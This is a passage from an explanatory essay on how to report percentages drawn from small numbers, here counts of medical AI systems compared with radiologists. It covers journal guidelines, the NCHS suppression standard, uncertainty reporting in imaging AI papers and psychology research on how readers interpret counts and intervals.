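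A combined result can differ greatly from the AI system's own. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two British readers with Google's system and asked pairs of readers to arbitrate. Before arbitration, the AI system or the remaining human reader had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still marked for recall, because the arbitrators overruled many correct warnings. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI system's 3,124 false alarms in the cases they reviewed. The final result was about as accurate as that of two human readers, but it does not show the extra cancers the AI system spotted or most of its mistakes.

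Some trials give AI more independence. In one with 31,301 women, which cancer.fr describes, examinations that the AI system rated as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. In November 2026 England launched a three-year trial with nearly 700,000 women to test whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The English trial won't show what share of AI systems can match a radiologist, however many women take part, because estimating that share depends on how many systems researchers test and how they choose them.

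## Why do medical papers report percentages from small numbers?

Medical papers usually give a count of people together with a percentage, in the format "n (%)". A trial report might list 150 (75%) of 200 participants as women and use the same format for every symptom and side effect in its tables. Researchers who count AI systems tend to keep this format, so Freeman and colleagues wrote "Thirty four (94%) of 36". Journals encourage it by generally asking for the count beside the percentage, and few specify a group size below which the percentage should be left out.

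### The case for "n (%)"

Percentages make it easier to compare groups of different sizes. *Summarizing Data*, the opening chapter of Lang and Secic's handbook *How to Report Statistics in Medicine* (2006), describes this common scale as their advantage. Few readers can tell at a glance whether 34 of 36 is a larger share than 23 of 25, the count under a strict reading of the review's own rules, but they can easily compare 94% with 92%. Percentages can also make a difference look more reliable than it is. The gap between 94% and 92% amounts to less than one system in 36.

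Percentages also keep tables uniform. A table of side effects may have dozens of rows and several columns, and readers can scan it quickly if every cell has the same format. Columns would be harder to compare if the large groups had percentages and the small ones had only counts.

The format also lets readers recover the count after rounding. In a group of 100 or fewer, each member is worth at least one percentage point, so no two counts round to the same whole percentage. For 36 systems, 94% can only mean 34. In larger groups, different counts can round to the same percentage. *Missing the point* (Barnett, 2018) gives the example of a study of 41,727 funding applications in which 20% of the applicants were women, which could mean any number from 8,137 to 8,554.

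All of this depends on knowing the denominator. The review's summary box gives only "94% of AI systems". A reader can work out that there were at least 16 systems, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 94%, but can't tell whether there were 16, 36 or 1,000.

Some statisticians dislike percentages at any sample size. Harrell (2018), a biostatistician, argued in a blog post that papers should use plain fractions such as 0.02 or 0.86, partly because readers often have to study the context to tell whether a percentage is absolute or relative. Tim Cole, who wrote widely cited guidelines on rounding, replied under the post that a whole-number percentage gives two significant digits efficiently and that a third is usually excessive. Harrell agreed that two digits are mostly enough for proportions between 0.15 and 0.85, but thought that those outside that range often need three.

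Reporting a percentage to three digits makes sense for a large sample, where the difference between 94.0% and 94.4% could be real, but the third digit adds nothing when there are only 36 systems.

### What journals ask authors to do

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* tells authors to report both a percentage and the absolute numbers from which they calculated it, and to show uncertainty "when possible", for instance with confidence intervals. It sets no minimum group size. The current version dates from January 2026, and none of the changes listed in ICMJE (2026) concern reporting numbers.

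By these rules, the abstract of the 2021 review did half of what it should have, because it gave the count but no interval.

ICMJE also warns that abstracts often disagree with the papers they summarise, which matters because many readers read only the abstract. In the review, for example, the abstract and the discussion attribute the same 34 of 36 systems to different sets of studies. *How to report the results of public health research* explains that such mismatches can arise when authors revise a number in the results and forget to change it in the abstract or the tables.

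*Basic Statistical Reporting for Articles Published in Biomedical Journals*, by Lang and Altman, sets out the SAMPL guidelines ("Statistical Analyses and Methods in the Published Literature"), which ask for the numerator and denominator of every percentage. Lang and Altman designed the guidelines for journals to copy into their instructions to authors. Most journals' instructions had no more than a paragraph or two on statistics, according to *Statistical analyses and methods in the published literature*, a version of the guidelines printed in a journal for medical writers.

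JMIR Publications, which publishes digital health journals, has more detailed rules. Authors must give a clear numerator and denominator, round percentages to a consistent number of decimal places, and leave out a decimal zero, so 50 of 200 is 25%, not 25.0%. Its model sentences include "Of 200 participants, 150 (75%) felt that…" and a version with the fraction in brackets, "(150/200, 75%)". For other rounding questions, it refers authors to the *AMA Manual of Style*, the American Medical Association's guide for authors and editors, and it generally follows the 11th edition.

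These rules require confidence intervals only for effect measures such as odds ratios, which compare one group with another. A simple share of a group isn't an effect measure, so an author could write "34/36, 94%" or even "5/5, 100%" in a JMIR journal, with no interval, and still follow the rules on percentages.

### When is a group too small for a percentage?

*Summarizing Data* gives firmer advice that authors should always report the numerator and denominator, and should use whole percentages when the sample is smaller than 100. When it is smaller than "say, 20", they should consider giving only the counts. In a study of seven patients, for instance, one patient is 14%, two are 29% and three are 43%, so a table of side effects with those percentages is no more informative than one with the counts 1, 2 and 3.

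Lang and Secic call the cutoff of 20 reasonable but arbitrary. It does seem arbitrary, because nothing changes suddenly at 20. Each member accounts for 5.3 percentage points in a group of 19 and 5 in a group of 20.

For very small groups, the handbook suggests showing all the data, since a summary is useful only when there is too much to show. The five laboratory studies in which AI beat a single radiologist would fit in a five-row table. The 36 systems would fit on a page, but 36 is above the handbook's cutoff for small samples, so its advice doesn't rule out "94%". The advice would apply to the smaller counts within the total, such as the two of three commercial systems that did worse than the first radiologist.

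Percentages from tiny groups are most misleading in comparisons. Indrayan (2007), in *Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research*, imagines an operation that helps two of five patients in one group and three of five in another. The response rates of 40% and 60% suggest a substantial gain, but the difference is one patient.

Indrayan describes two other mistakes that can occur in a count of AI systems. In the first, 42% of 200 people surveyed prefer surgery to medication. Readers may assume that the other 58% prefer medication, but 28% have no preference. Readers of "94% were less accurate" may likewise assume that 6% were more accurate, but one of the two remaining systems was ahead of one radiologist and roughly level with another. The second mistake is to count knees or hips instead of patients. Two knees of the same person are not independent, and a percentage of knees can make a study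 seem larger than it is. Counting 32 entries in one competition can have the same effect.

Some editors don't accept a minimum denominator for percentages. *Best practices for rounding numbers*, a post on the blog Radiology Behind the Scenes about editing radiology papers, gives a percentage even for a single-digit denominator, with 5 of 9 as 56%. This is reasonable in that a percentage does little harm next to its count, and readers may calculate it themselves if the author leaves it out. But the argument fails once someone copies the percentage without the count, as the pharmaceutical news site pharmaphorum did with the 94%.

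### How many decimal places?

The rules on decimal places contradict one another, and the 94% happens to fall where they disagree.

| Source | Rule | 34 of 36 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| *Summarizing Data* | Whole numbers for samples under 100 | 94% |
| Radiology Behind the Scenes | No more digits than the denominator has | 94% |
| Barnett | One decimal place between 90% and 100% | 94.4% |

*Results*, a chapter from another handbook on scientific writing, advises one decimal place unless the sample is very large (around 1,000 or more). Following this advice would also give 94.4%. The advice reverses the usual reasoning, because a larger sample justifies more digits.

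Barnett took his rule from Cole's guidelines. It includes the extra decimal because differences near 100% can matter a great deal. A test with a sensitivity of 99.9% misses one case in 1,000, and rounding it to 100% would hide that. The rule works well for tests on thousands of patients, but it does not adjust for sample size.

Barnett wanted to know how often papers follow such guidelines. He wrote a program to extract every number followed by a percent sign from the abstracts of research articles published in 2017 in 23 journals, including *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *Nature*, *PLOS ONE* and the *Lancet* family. After he removed labels such as "95% confidence interval", he had 43,119 percentages from 9,482 abstracts. The program then compared the number of decimal places in each with the ideal number.

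Only 55% of the percentages had the ideal number of decimal places, while 33% had too many and 12% had too few. Only 21% of the abstracts had every percentage right. The worst case was probably a study of vitamin E in cooked food, which reported that deep-frying retained "162.48-4214.53%" of the vitamin. Too few decimals can also mislead. One abstract compared 263 (3%) of 8,313 patients with 158 (2%) of 8,261. The true percentages were 3.2% and 1.9%, a larger gap than the rounded figures show.

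Only two of the 23 journals had a specific rule on decimal places in their online instructions, and both told authors not to use decimals when the sample was smaller than 100. Barnett called this sensible advice but couldn't apply it, because his program didn't extract sample sizes. The program marked "1 of 25 (4%)" as having too few decimals, although the author was right to leave them out, and it would have marked "34 (94%) of 36" the same way. Some of the 12% were therefore not mistakes, and Barnett said his overall figure probably overstates the problem.

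This paper's own abstract reports a percentage from a small sample. The share of percentages that were ideal ranged from 53% for *JAMA* to 80% for *Lancet Planetary Health*, but the 80% is 24 of only 30. The Wilson interval for 24 of 30 is 63% to 90%, so *Lancet Planetary Health* may not have been the best of the 23 journals. Barnett gave the sample size in the results section and graphed an interval for each journal, but the abstract gives the 80% without either. He also noted that he did not adjust for clustering, although the abstracts in his sample contained four or five percentages each on average, and an author who uses too many decimals once will probably do so again.

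### A standard for withholding percentages

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the American agency that publishes figures on births, deaths and health, has to decide thousands of times a year whether a percentage is reliable enough to print. Many of its reports consist of large tables with no room for confidence intervals, and nobody can judge every cell individually. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, describe the rule that its analysts apply:

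1. They check that the denominator is at least 30. If the data are clustered, the effective sample size must also be at least 30. They suppress any percentage that falls short, which means leaving it out of the table.
2. They calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the cautious "exact" kind, with an adjustment for complex surveys. If it is 30 percentage points wide or more, they suppress the percentage. If it is no more than 5 points wide, the percentage passes.
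3. For widths in between, they divide the width by the percentage itself to get the relative width. If this is above 130%, they suppress the percentage.
4. They send some results to a senior reviewer. These include any count of zero or of the whole group, and any survey estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of clusters minus the number of strata (the groups into which the survey divided the population before sampling).
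5. They test the complement, which is 100% minus the percentage. If the percentage passes but its complement fails, they print it with a footnote saying that the complement may be unreliable.

The agency considers relative width because an interval of a given width is a larger share of a small percentage than of a large one. In one of its examples, 2.0% of non-Hispanic Black children aged 8 to 17 had elevated blood pressure, with an interval 6.1 points wide. That width is 305% of the estimate, so the estimate fails the relative-width test. The other 98.0% had normal or borderline blood pressure, and that estimate passes because 6.1 points is only 6.2% of it. The survey examined 447 of these children, but because of clustering and other features of its design, the sample was equivalent to about 145 independently sampled children.

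The agency wrote the standard for health surveys and vital statistics, but the arithmetic is the same whether the denominator counts people or AI systems. The table applies the standard to several counts. The 18 of 36 is hypothetical, and the chatbot answers come from the study of wrist injuries by Ying and colleagues.

| Count | Interval width | Relative width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 of 36 systems, if independent | 18 points | 19% | Print, with a footnote |
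| 34 of 36 systems, allowing for clustering | Not needed | Not needed | Suppress |
| 36 of 36 systems | 10 points | 10% | Send for review |
| 18 of 36 systems | 34 points | 68% | Suppress |
| 8 of 44 chatbot answers, if independent | 25 points | 135% | Suppress |
| 5 of 5 systems | Not needed | Not needed | Suppress |

If the 36 systems are independent, the 94% passes comfortably, but the 5.6% for the two exceptions fails because its interval is 18 points wide, more than three times the percentage itself. Readers would learn from the footnote that the 94% is fairly reliable but that the share of systems that did as well as a radiologist is not. The 5.6% could appear in a table of its own only if there were roughly 200 independent systems with the same share of exceptions.

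When clustering is taken into account, the 94% fails the first step. The effective sample size falls below the minimum of 30 as soon as the correlation between systems in the same study exceeds 0.007, and systems tested together are surely more alike than that. The clustered standard error of 6.1 percentage points gives an effective sample size of about 14, less than half the minimum. Even if the effective sample size were large enough, the 94% would still need review because three studies provide only two degrees of freedom. Parker and colleagues set the limit at eight because below it the relative standard error of the variance is 50% or more. With two degrees of freedom it is about 100%, which makes the estimate of uncertainty almost worthless.

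In the review's second count, all 36 systems did worse than a group of radiologists. When every member of a group gives the same result, the usual formula for the effective sample size divides zero by zero, so under the standard, analysts use the ordinary sample size instead. As a result, 36 of 36 passes the first step and 34 of 36 doesn't, although the systems are just as clustered in both counts. A human reviewer would have to notice this inconsistency.

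The 5 of 5 fails because five is less than the minimum of 30. Earlier NCHS publications often relied on the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the percentage, and marked or suppressed estimates when it was above 30%. By that measure alone, 5 of 5 would have seemed perfectly precise, because its estimated standard error is zero, as in the Wald interval.

A cutoff based only on sample size is weak because precision also depends on the percentage itself. The imaginary 18 of 36 covers as many systems as the real count, but its share is 50% rather than close to 100%, which makes its interval too wide to pass. A rule that permits percentages for samples of 20 or more would still allow it.

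Of the chatbot answers, 18% were inaccurate. That figure narrowly fails, even without accounting for the answers coming from only four chatbots. If the researchers had reported that 82% of the answers were free of inaccurate statements, the same data would have passed with a footnote. An author could exploit this to publish a weak result by always reporting the larger share.

The standard doesn't imply that the *BMJ* should have withheld the 94%. Suppression makes sense in a table of hundreds of figures, where readers have no other warning. In shorter reports, NCHS analysts can print a percentage that fails the standard if they justify it and add a note. A journal article has plenty of room for a count and an interval. The standard also isn't especially strict. Parker (2022), in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, reported that it had generally led the agency to publish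 more estimates than its earlier criteria did. A similar standard now covers rates and counts (National Center for Health Statistics, 2023).

### How often medical AI papers report uncertainty

Researchers who develop AI for medical images rarely give confidence intervals, even for the performance of a single system. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of how much performance varied, and only one (0.5%) reported confidence intervals.

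A year later the group added 126 papers from the same conference on classification, which sorts images into categories such as diseased and healthy. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) found confidence intervals in 12% of classification papers and 1% of segmentation papers "that reported performance uncertainty". It isn't clear whether the 12% is of all 126 classification papers, which would be about 15 papers, or only of those that reported some kind of uncertainty, which would be perhaps half as many. The 1% favours the second reading, because one of 221 segmentation papers would round to 0%, while one of the hundred or so that reported uncertainty would be 1%.

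*Summarizing Data* warns that a percentage is ambiguous without its denominator. In its example, 800 of 1,000 men with heart disease have high cholesterol, and 250 of those 800 are sedentary. Those 250 are 31% of the men with high cholesterol but only 25% of all the men.

More papers reported a standard deviation, but it was rarely informative. Only five segmentation papers and no classification papers calculated one on an independent test set. The others used overlapping splits of the same data, compared different training runs, or didn't explain their method.

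The 2025 paper is mainly about claims that a new system is better than the old ones. More than 80% of the papers it covers made such a claim, usually with the best score in bold type. Only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers tested the claim for statistical significance. The typical lead was one percentage point of accuracy on a test set of 500 images.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated how often a lead like that would be due to luck. For classification, they relied on the fact that only the images on which two systems disagree can show which is better. Suppose system A is right on 75% of 500 images and system B on 74%, and both are right on the same 67%. A alone is right on 40 images, and B alone on 35. With a neutral prior, the chance that B is really at least as good as A is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, A alone is right on 320 and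 B alone on 280, and the chance falls to about 5%. The researchers likewise concluded that a test set would have to be at least eight times the usual size to support a lead of one percentage point.

Papers don't usually report how often the systems were right on the same images, so the researchers assumed a figure taken from other datasets. Their conclusion hardly changed when they tried higher and lower values. They estimated that the chance of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers.

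A reviewer who later counted how many new systems had beaten their predecessors would therefore be counting results that chance could often have reversed. The DREAM challenge was different because its test sets were large and most of the gaps were wide.

The 86% is also a percentage from a small number. Only 43 of the 126 classification papers gave the details needed for the calculation, and 86% of 43 is 37 papers. Treated as a sample, 37 of 43 has a Wilson interval of 73% to 93%. The abstract gives the 86% without the 43, and one graph's caption applies it to all the classification papers at the conference.

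Regulators are stricter than conferences. According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies applying for approval of an AI-enabled device to give confidence intervals with their performance estimates. This requirement covers only how well the individual device performs. A company doesn't have to show what share of devices perform well in order to sell its own.

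### Do the guidelines for AI studies cover a percentage of systems?

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper on a given type of study should contain. ICMJE encourages journals to ask for them. The EQUATOR Network's library of guidelines includes STARD for diagnostic studies, TRIPOD+AI for prediction models and PRISMA for systematic reviews. Several deal specifically with medical AI, including the four in the table.

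| Guideline | Type of study | What its percentages usually describe |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of AI diagnostic tests | Patients or images |
| TRIPOD+AI | Models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome | Patients |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Large language models in health care | Patients, documents or answers |
| CHART | Health advice from chatbots | Answers |

STARD asks for estimates of diagnostic accuracy with their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals, and STARD-AI extends it to AI. TRIPOD+AI asks for confidence intervals around a model's performance. TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD+AI to language models and also requires researchers to explain how they prompted the model and judged its output. CHART asks researchers to report which chatbot and version they used, what they typed, and how they assessed the answers.

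All four deal with how well a system performs on patients, images or questions, and none is designed for a percentage of systems. An author can follow them fully without treating the systems as a sample. A figure such as 94% appears only later, when a reviewer sorts the systems into better and worse and counts them.

The best-fitting rule is therefore one of the oldest and most general, ICMJE's request for confidence intervals "when possible". It applies to any finding that an author can quantify, including a share of 36 systems. But the request gives no guidance on which interval to use, or on what to do when most of the systems come from one competition. André and colleagues hope their work will lead to consensus guidelines on reporting uncertainty in medical imaging, although they too studied the performance of individual models on sets of images.

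## What do readers take from a percentage, a count or an interval?

Journals ask for a count beside each percentage so that readers can judge how much to trust the percentage. This helps only if readers consider the count. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have been testing whether people do, mostly with examples involving coins, births and medical risks.

### Neglect of sample size

*Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1982, reprinted from 1971) opens with a question given to researchers at two psychology meetings. An experiment on 20 people has given a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). How likely is it that another 10 people, analysed separately with a one-tailed test, will also give a significant result? The median answer was about 85%.

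The right answer is a little under half. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, the expected z for half as many people is 2.23/√2, or 1.58, just below the 1.645 needed for significance. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022), only 9 of 84 researchers answered between 40% and 60%. Under the law of large numbers, a large random sample will probably resemble its population. Tversky and Kahneman jokingly gave the name "law of small numbers" to the belief that small samples will too.

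"Belief in the law of small numbers" became very influential on thin evidence. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, called the paper "shockingly sparse" on its methods, participants and findings, and knew of no replication. Syed recommended a plan by Hong and Feldman to test lay people on reworded versions of the paper's problems, with several sample sizes instead of one.

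The better-known test is the hospital problem, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1972. About 45 babies are born each day in one hospital and about 15 in another. Over a year, which hospital has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys? The correct answer is the smaller hospital. The binomial distribution gives about 55 such days there and 25 in the larger one. In the version in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), 53 of 95 students said the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller. Only 22% were right, less than the third expected from random guessing. The 1972 paper also asked the reverse question, about days with fewer boys. *Preservice Mathematics Teachers' Understanding of Sampling* reports that 20% of the students were right on each form.

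Another problem from the 1974 article is closer to a count of AI systems. An urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and eight white. Who should be more confident that the urn is mostly red? Each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them, so the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, for the small sample and 2⁴, or 16 to 1, for the large one. Most people think the small sample is much stronger evidence, because 80% of its balls are red, compared with 60% in the large one. A reader with the same intuition would be more impressed by 5 of 5 AI systems beating a radiologist in laboratory studies (100%) than by 34 of 36 doing worse (94%).

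People do sometimes take sample size into account. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, tried to explain why people did so in some experiments and not in others. They proposed that people understand that a larger sample gives a more trustworthy estimate, but that this intuition doesn't help them work out how widely the results of many samples would vary, which the hospital problem requires. Most readers could probably use the intuition to judge that "34 of 36" deserves less trust than "340 of 360". It is harder to say how far the 94% might be from the true share.

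Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman (2007), in *Intuitive t tests*, measured how much weight people give to sample size. They showed 203 undergraduates pairs of products with the average rating, the number of raters and the standard deviation of the ratings, and asked how confident they were that one product was better. The researchers chose the high and low values of each factor so that every change had the same effect on statistical power, which means a student who reasoned like a statistician would have given the three equal weight. The students gave most weight to the average, less to the number of raters and very little to the standard deviation. Seeing all the individual ratings didn't make them use the number of raters or the standard deviation more.

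Scientific education doesn't remove the problem. Bishop and colleagues tested 100 people who had studied life or social sciences at university for at least a term. Six of the 12 quiz questions were about sample size, and each had four options. Only two people got more than four of the six right, and 20 got all six wrong. Someone guessing at random would get all six wrong 18% of the time, so many participants did about as well as guessers. The participants then played 80 rounds of a game in which they judged whether two groups of data points came from the same population, and could wait while the groups grew from 10 points to 320. They improved at the game, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples, but their quiz scores didn't rise.

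Yet in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, readers with doctorate-level training gave large studies an average confidence rating of 72.5 and small ones 49.8. Sample size mattered more to them than whether the evidence came from a single study (57.2) or a meta-analysis (64.2). The 215 psychological scientists surveyed in *Challenging the N-Heuristic* also rated a large sample highly as a sign that a finding would replicate.

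The design probably explains part of the difference from the older results. Each participant in the doctorate group rated both large and small studies, which makes sample size hard to overlook, whereas someone who reads a news item about one review has nothing to compare it with. Attitudes may also have changed, since psychologists have spent years discussing small-sample findings that failed to replicate. But people can value large samples without knowing how much a small one can mislead, and Bishop's quiz tested that knowledge.

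People can also trust large samples too little. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin paid participants for accurate answers about coin flips. The participants overestimated how often a short series would split evenly and underestimated how often a very long one would come close to 50% heads. Readers with both biases would put too much faith in a count of 36 systems and too little in a count of thousands.

### Percentages or frequencies?

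Many guides to communicating risk recommend frequencies, such as "2 in 100", over percentages. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who studied "natural frequencies". The earlier comparison of the DREAM winner with a radiologist used these. Among 10,000 women, the system flagged 54 with cancer and about 1,190 without it. A flagged woman's chance of having cancer is 54 out of 1,244, or about 4%, compared with 14% for a woman the radiologist recalled. Most people would need a formula to work this out from the same facts given as percentages.

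Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave problems of this kind to 48 doctors in a 1998 study. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when the problems used probabilities and in 46% when they used natural frequencies.

In 2011 Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz published a randomised trial that seemed to contradict this. They gave 2,944 American adults tables of the benefits and harms of treatments in one of five formats, then asked them 18 questions. The average score was 13.8 with percentages and 13.1 with frequencies whose denominators varied between 100, 1,000 and 10,000. On two questions about the difference between treatments, people given percentages got 72% of answers right, compared with 43% for people given frequencies out of 1,000. Woloshin and Schwartz concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for presenting benefits and harms.

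Gigerenzer (2011) replied in *What are natural frequencies?* that the contradiction "lies in the definitions, not in the data". He and Hoffrage had defined a natural frequency as the joint frequency of two events, such as having cancer and being flagged. Natural frequencies replace conditional probabilities such as sensitivity. The trial had tested simple frequencies, which restate a percentage in a different form.

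"34 of 36" is not a natural frequency by Gigerenzer's definition, because it describes only one property of the systems. The experiments with doctors therefore don't show that readers understand it better than "94%". The trial by Woloshin and Schwartz is more relevant. Frequencies with varying denominators produced the lowest score in that trial, and counts of AI systems also have denominators that vary between studies. Readers who have to compare 34 of 36 with 23 of 25 may therefore find percentages easier.

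Some medical writers still use the looser definition. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review about communicating the risk of broken bones, defines natural frequencies as statements about "X out of 100 people like you" and calls them consistently easier to understand than percentages. The evidence on simple frequencies doesn't support "consistently". *Evidence-Based Risk Communication*, a systematic review by Zipkin, Umscheid and colleagues (2014), found that comparisons of frequencies with percentages were inconclusive. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70 with varying levels* tested several formats for survival rates and side effects of breast cancer treatment in two experiments, and neither found a significant effect of format on understanding.

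A format may help readers with one task and not with another, so the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which published a series of systematic reviews in 2025, sorted the evidence by task. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues) covers tasks with a single probability, such as finding it, remembering it or calculating with it. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues) covers comparisons between probabilities. Under this scheme, reading "34 of 36" and comparing it with another count are different tasks, so there may be no single best format for both.

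### Overlooked denominators

Frequencies can also distort how large a share seems. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of every 100, although the second kills almost twice as large a share. This effect, which psychologists call denominator neglect, would make "1,445 of 1,537 AI systems failed" sound worse than "34 of 36", although both are 94%. The larger count would be stronger evidence about the failure rate, but readers might mistake it for a higher rate.

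Writing a figure as "1 in X" has a similar effect. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, people had two to four times greater odds of calling an increase "high" or "very high" when they read it as "1 in X" than when they read it as a percentage. Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, confirm that people's perception of a health risk depends on the number's format and on whether it is framed as a gain or a loss. They found much weaker evidence that the format changes what people do about their health.

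So an author could make the two exceptions among the 36 systems seem more common by writing "1 in 18" instead of "5.6%". An author who wanted to favour AI could lead with the number of systems that matched a radiologist and leave readers to infer how many failed.

### Why advice on patients' risks carries over only partly

When patients read in a leaflet that 2 in 100 people will have a side effect, the 100 is only a convenient scale, and the estimate may come from a trial with thousands of participants. The 36 in "34 of 36" is the actual sample size, so readers can use it to judge how much chance could have affected the percentage.

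Standard advice for leaflets could therefore mislead readers here. The advice is to use the same denominator throughout, usually 100 or 1,000, so that risks are easier to compare. Another common recommendation is the icon array, a picture of perhaps 100 small figures with some coloured in, which reduces denominator neglect according to *Beyond Fracture Probability*. But turning 34 of 36 into "94 in 100 AI systems", or drawing 100 systems with 94 coloured, would suggest that researchers tested almost three times as many systems as they did. An icon array for this result should have 36 icons.

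Patients and hospital buyers also want to know different things. A patient wants to know what is likely to happen, and "2 in 100" is a reasonable basis for a personal forecast. A hospital buyer can't use "34 of 36" in the same way, because most of the systems were never on sale. Most experiments on risk formats take the figure as given and test whether people understand it, but a better format won't make the figure apply to the reader's own choice.

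### A large share mistaken for a large difference

When 90% of people in a poll prefer product A to product B, each of them may prefer it only slightly. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau, in *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B, A Must Be Much*, found that consumers take such a result to mean that people like A much more than B on average. Their data and simulations showed that a slight difference in average liking is more probable.

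The same mistake is possible with AI systems, because 94% of them can fall behind the radiologist whether their average shortfall is small or large. If the shortfalls followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an average shortfall of 1.6 points would put 94% of the systems behind. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would have to be 16 points.

Readers who assumed a large gap would have been roughly right in this case, because most of the systems fell well short. But the percentage didn't show the size of the gap, and "34 of 36" wouldn't have either.

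### How readers interpret intervals

Authors may leave out intervals because they expect readers to trust an uncertain figure less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in a 2020 paper with five experiments and 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment, presented with a numerical range, a verbal statement of uncertainty, or neither. Those told about the uncertainty saw the figures as less certain, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

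This is a good reason to print "82% to 98%" rather than write that the figure "may be imprecise", but it doesn't prove that readers respond to the range correctly. They might have been right to lose more trust in a figure that comes mostly from one competition.

Readers may accept an interval without understanding it. Rink Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) showed 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands a 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, with six statements about it, all of which Hoekstra's team considered false. The researchers agreed with an average of 3.45 statements, and the first-year students, most of whom had no training in statistics, agreed with 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six.

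The test was strict, because many textbooks would accept one of its six statements, that "we can be 95% confident" that the true mean lies in the interval. More than half of the researchers also accepted that the mean had a 95% probability of being in the range. That is wrong for a confidence interval, but for a count of 34 of 36 this mistake would do little harm, because a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has the same limits to the nearest percentage point.

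A more serious mistake is to misunderstand what the interval describes. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman (2020) asked people to imagine sliding boulders across ice in a contest and say how much they would pay for a special boulder that usually slid further. Some saw a graph with 95% confidence intervals for the average distances. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show how much individual slides vary. Both graphs described the same boulders, but people who saw the confidence intervals offered more money and overestimated the special boulder's advantage. In a second experiment, people who saw only the uncertainty in the average underestimated how much individual outcomes varied.

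A confidence interval for an average shrinks as the sample grows, but individual outcomes vary as much as before. With enough slides, the intervals for two boulders can be far apart even if the worse boulder still wins nearly half the time.

A reader of "94% (82% to 98%)" could make a similar mistake and think the systems' accuracy ranged from 82% to 98%. The reader could also take the interval as the range of failure rates across the studies, but none of the three studies had a failure rate inside it.

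Predicting results for new systems requires a different range. If another 36 systems were exchangeable with the first 36, Laplace's uniform prior would give a 95% prediction range of 28 to 36 failures, or 78% to 100%. The interval is even less useful for describing the outcome for a single system, which either matches the radiologist or doesn't.

### From the experiments to the three ways of writing the result

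None of these experiments tested how people read a percentage of AI systems. The nearest is probably *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised crossover trial in which 329 people judged a diagnostic test for an infection. They saw its results both as natural frequencies and as odds with likelihood ratios, which compare how often a result occurs in people with and without the infection. They found the likelihood ratios harder to understand (a median rating of −15, compared with 19 for natural frequencies), yet rated the test as more accurate in that format (8, compared with −12). The format of a number can therefore change how accurate a medical test seems, although the participants judged a single test rather than a percentage of a group of tests.

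The table separates what researchers measured from what their results suggest about the 94%.

| Wording | Measured in other settings | Inferred for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| "94%" | People confuse a large share with a large average difference | Readers may think that AI did far worse, and can't judge how many systems there were |
| "34 of 36" | People use sample size, but give it less weight than the average | Readers may notice that the sample is small but underestimate the role of chance |
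| "94% (82% to 98%)" | Ranges barely reduce trust, and people confuse uncertainty in an average with variation in outcomes | Readers may accept the range but take it for the systems' accuracy |

The inference in the first row is the safest, at least for the missing denominator, because readers can't use a number they aren't given. The inference about ranges is the weakest, because Hofman and colleagues used graphs of a continuous quantity. People might read "82% to 98%" quite differently, since it is a range in brackets for a share of yes-or-no verdicts.

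An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign readers to one of the three wordings, then ask how many systems the study had tested, how far a typical system fell short of the radiologist, and how many of the next ten similar systems would fall short. Readers should also be able to answer "can't tell", which is the correct answer about the size of the shortfall under all three wordings. The researchers would need about 390 readers for each wording to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of correct answers with the usual 80% power.

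## How should a result from a few systems be written?

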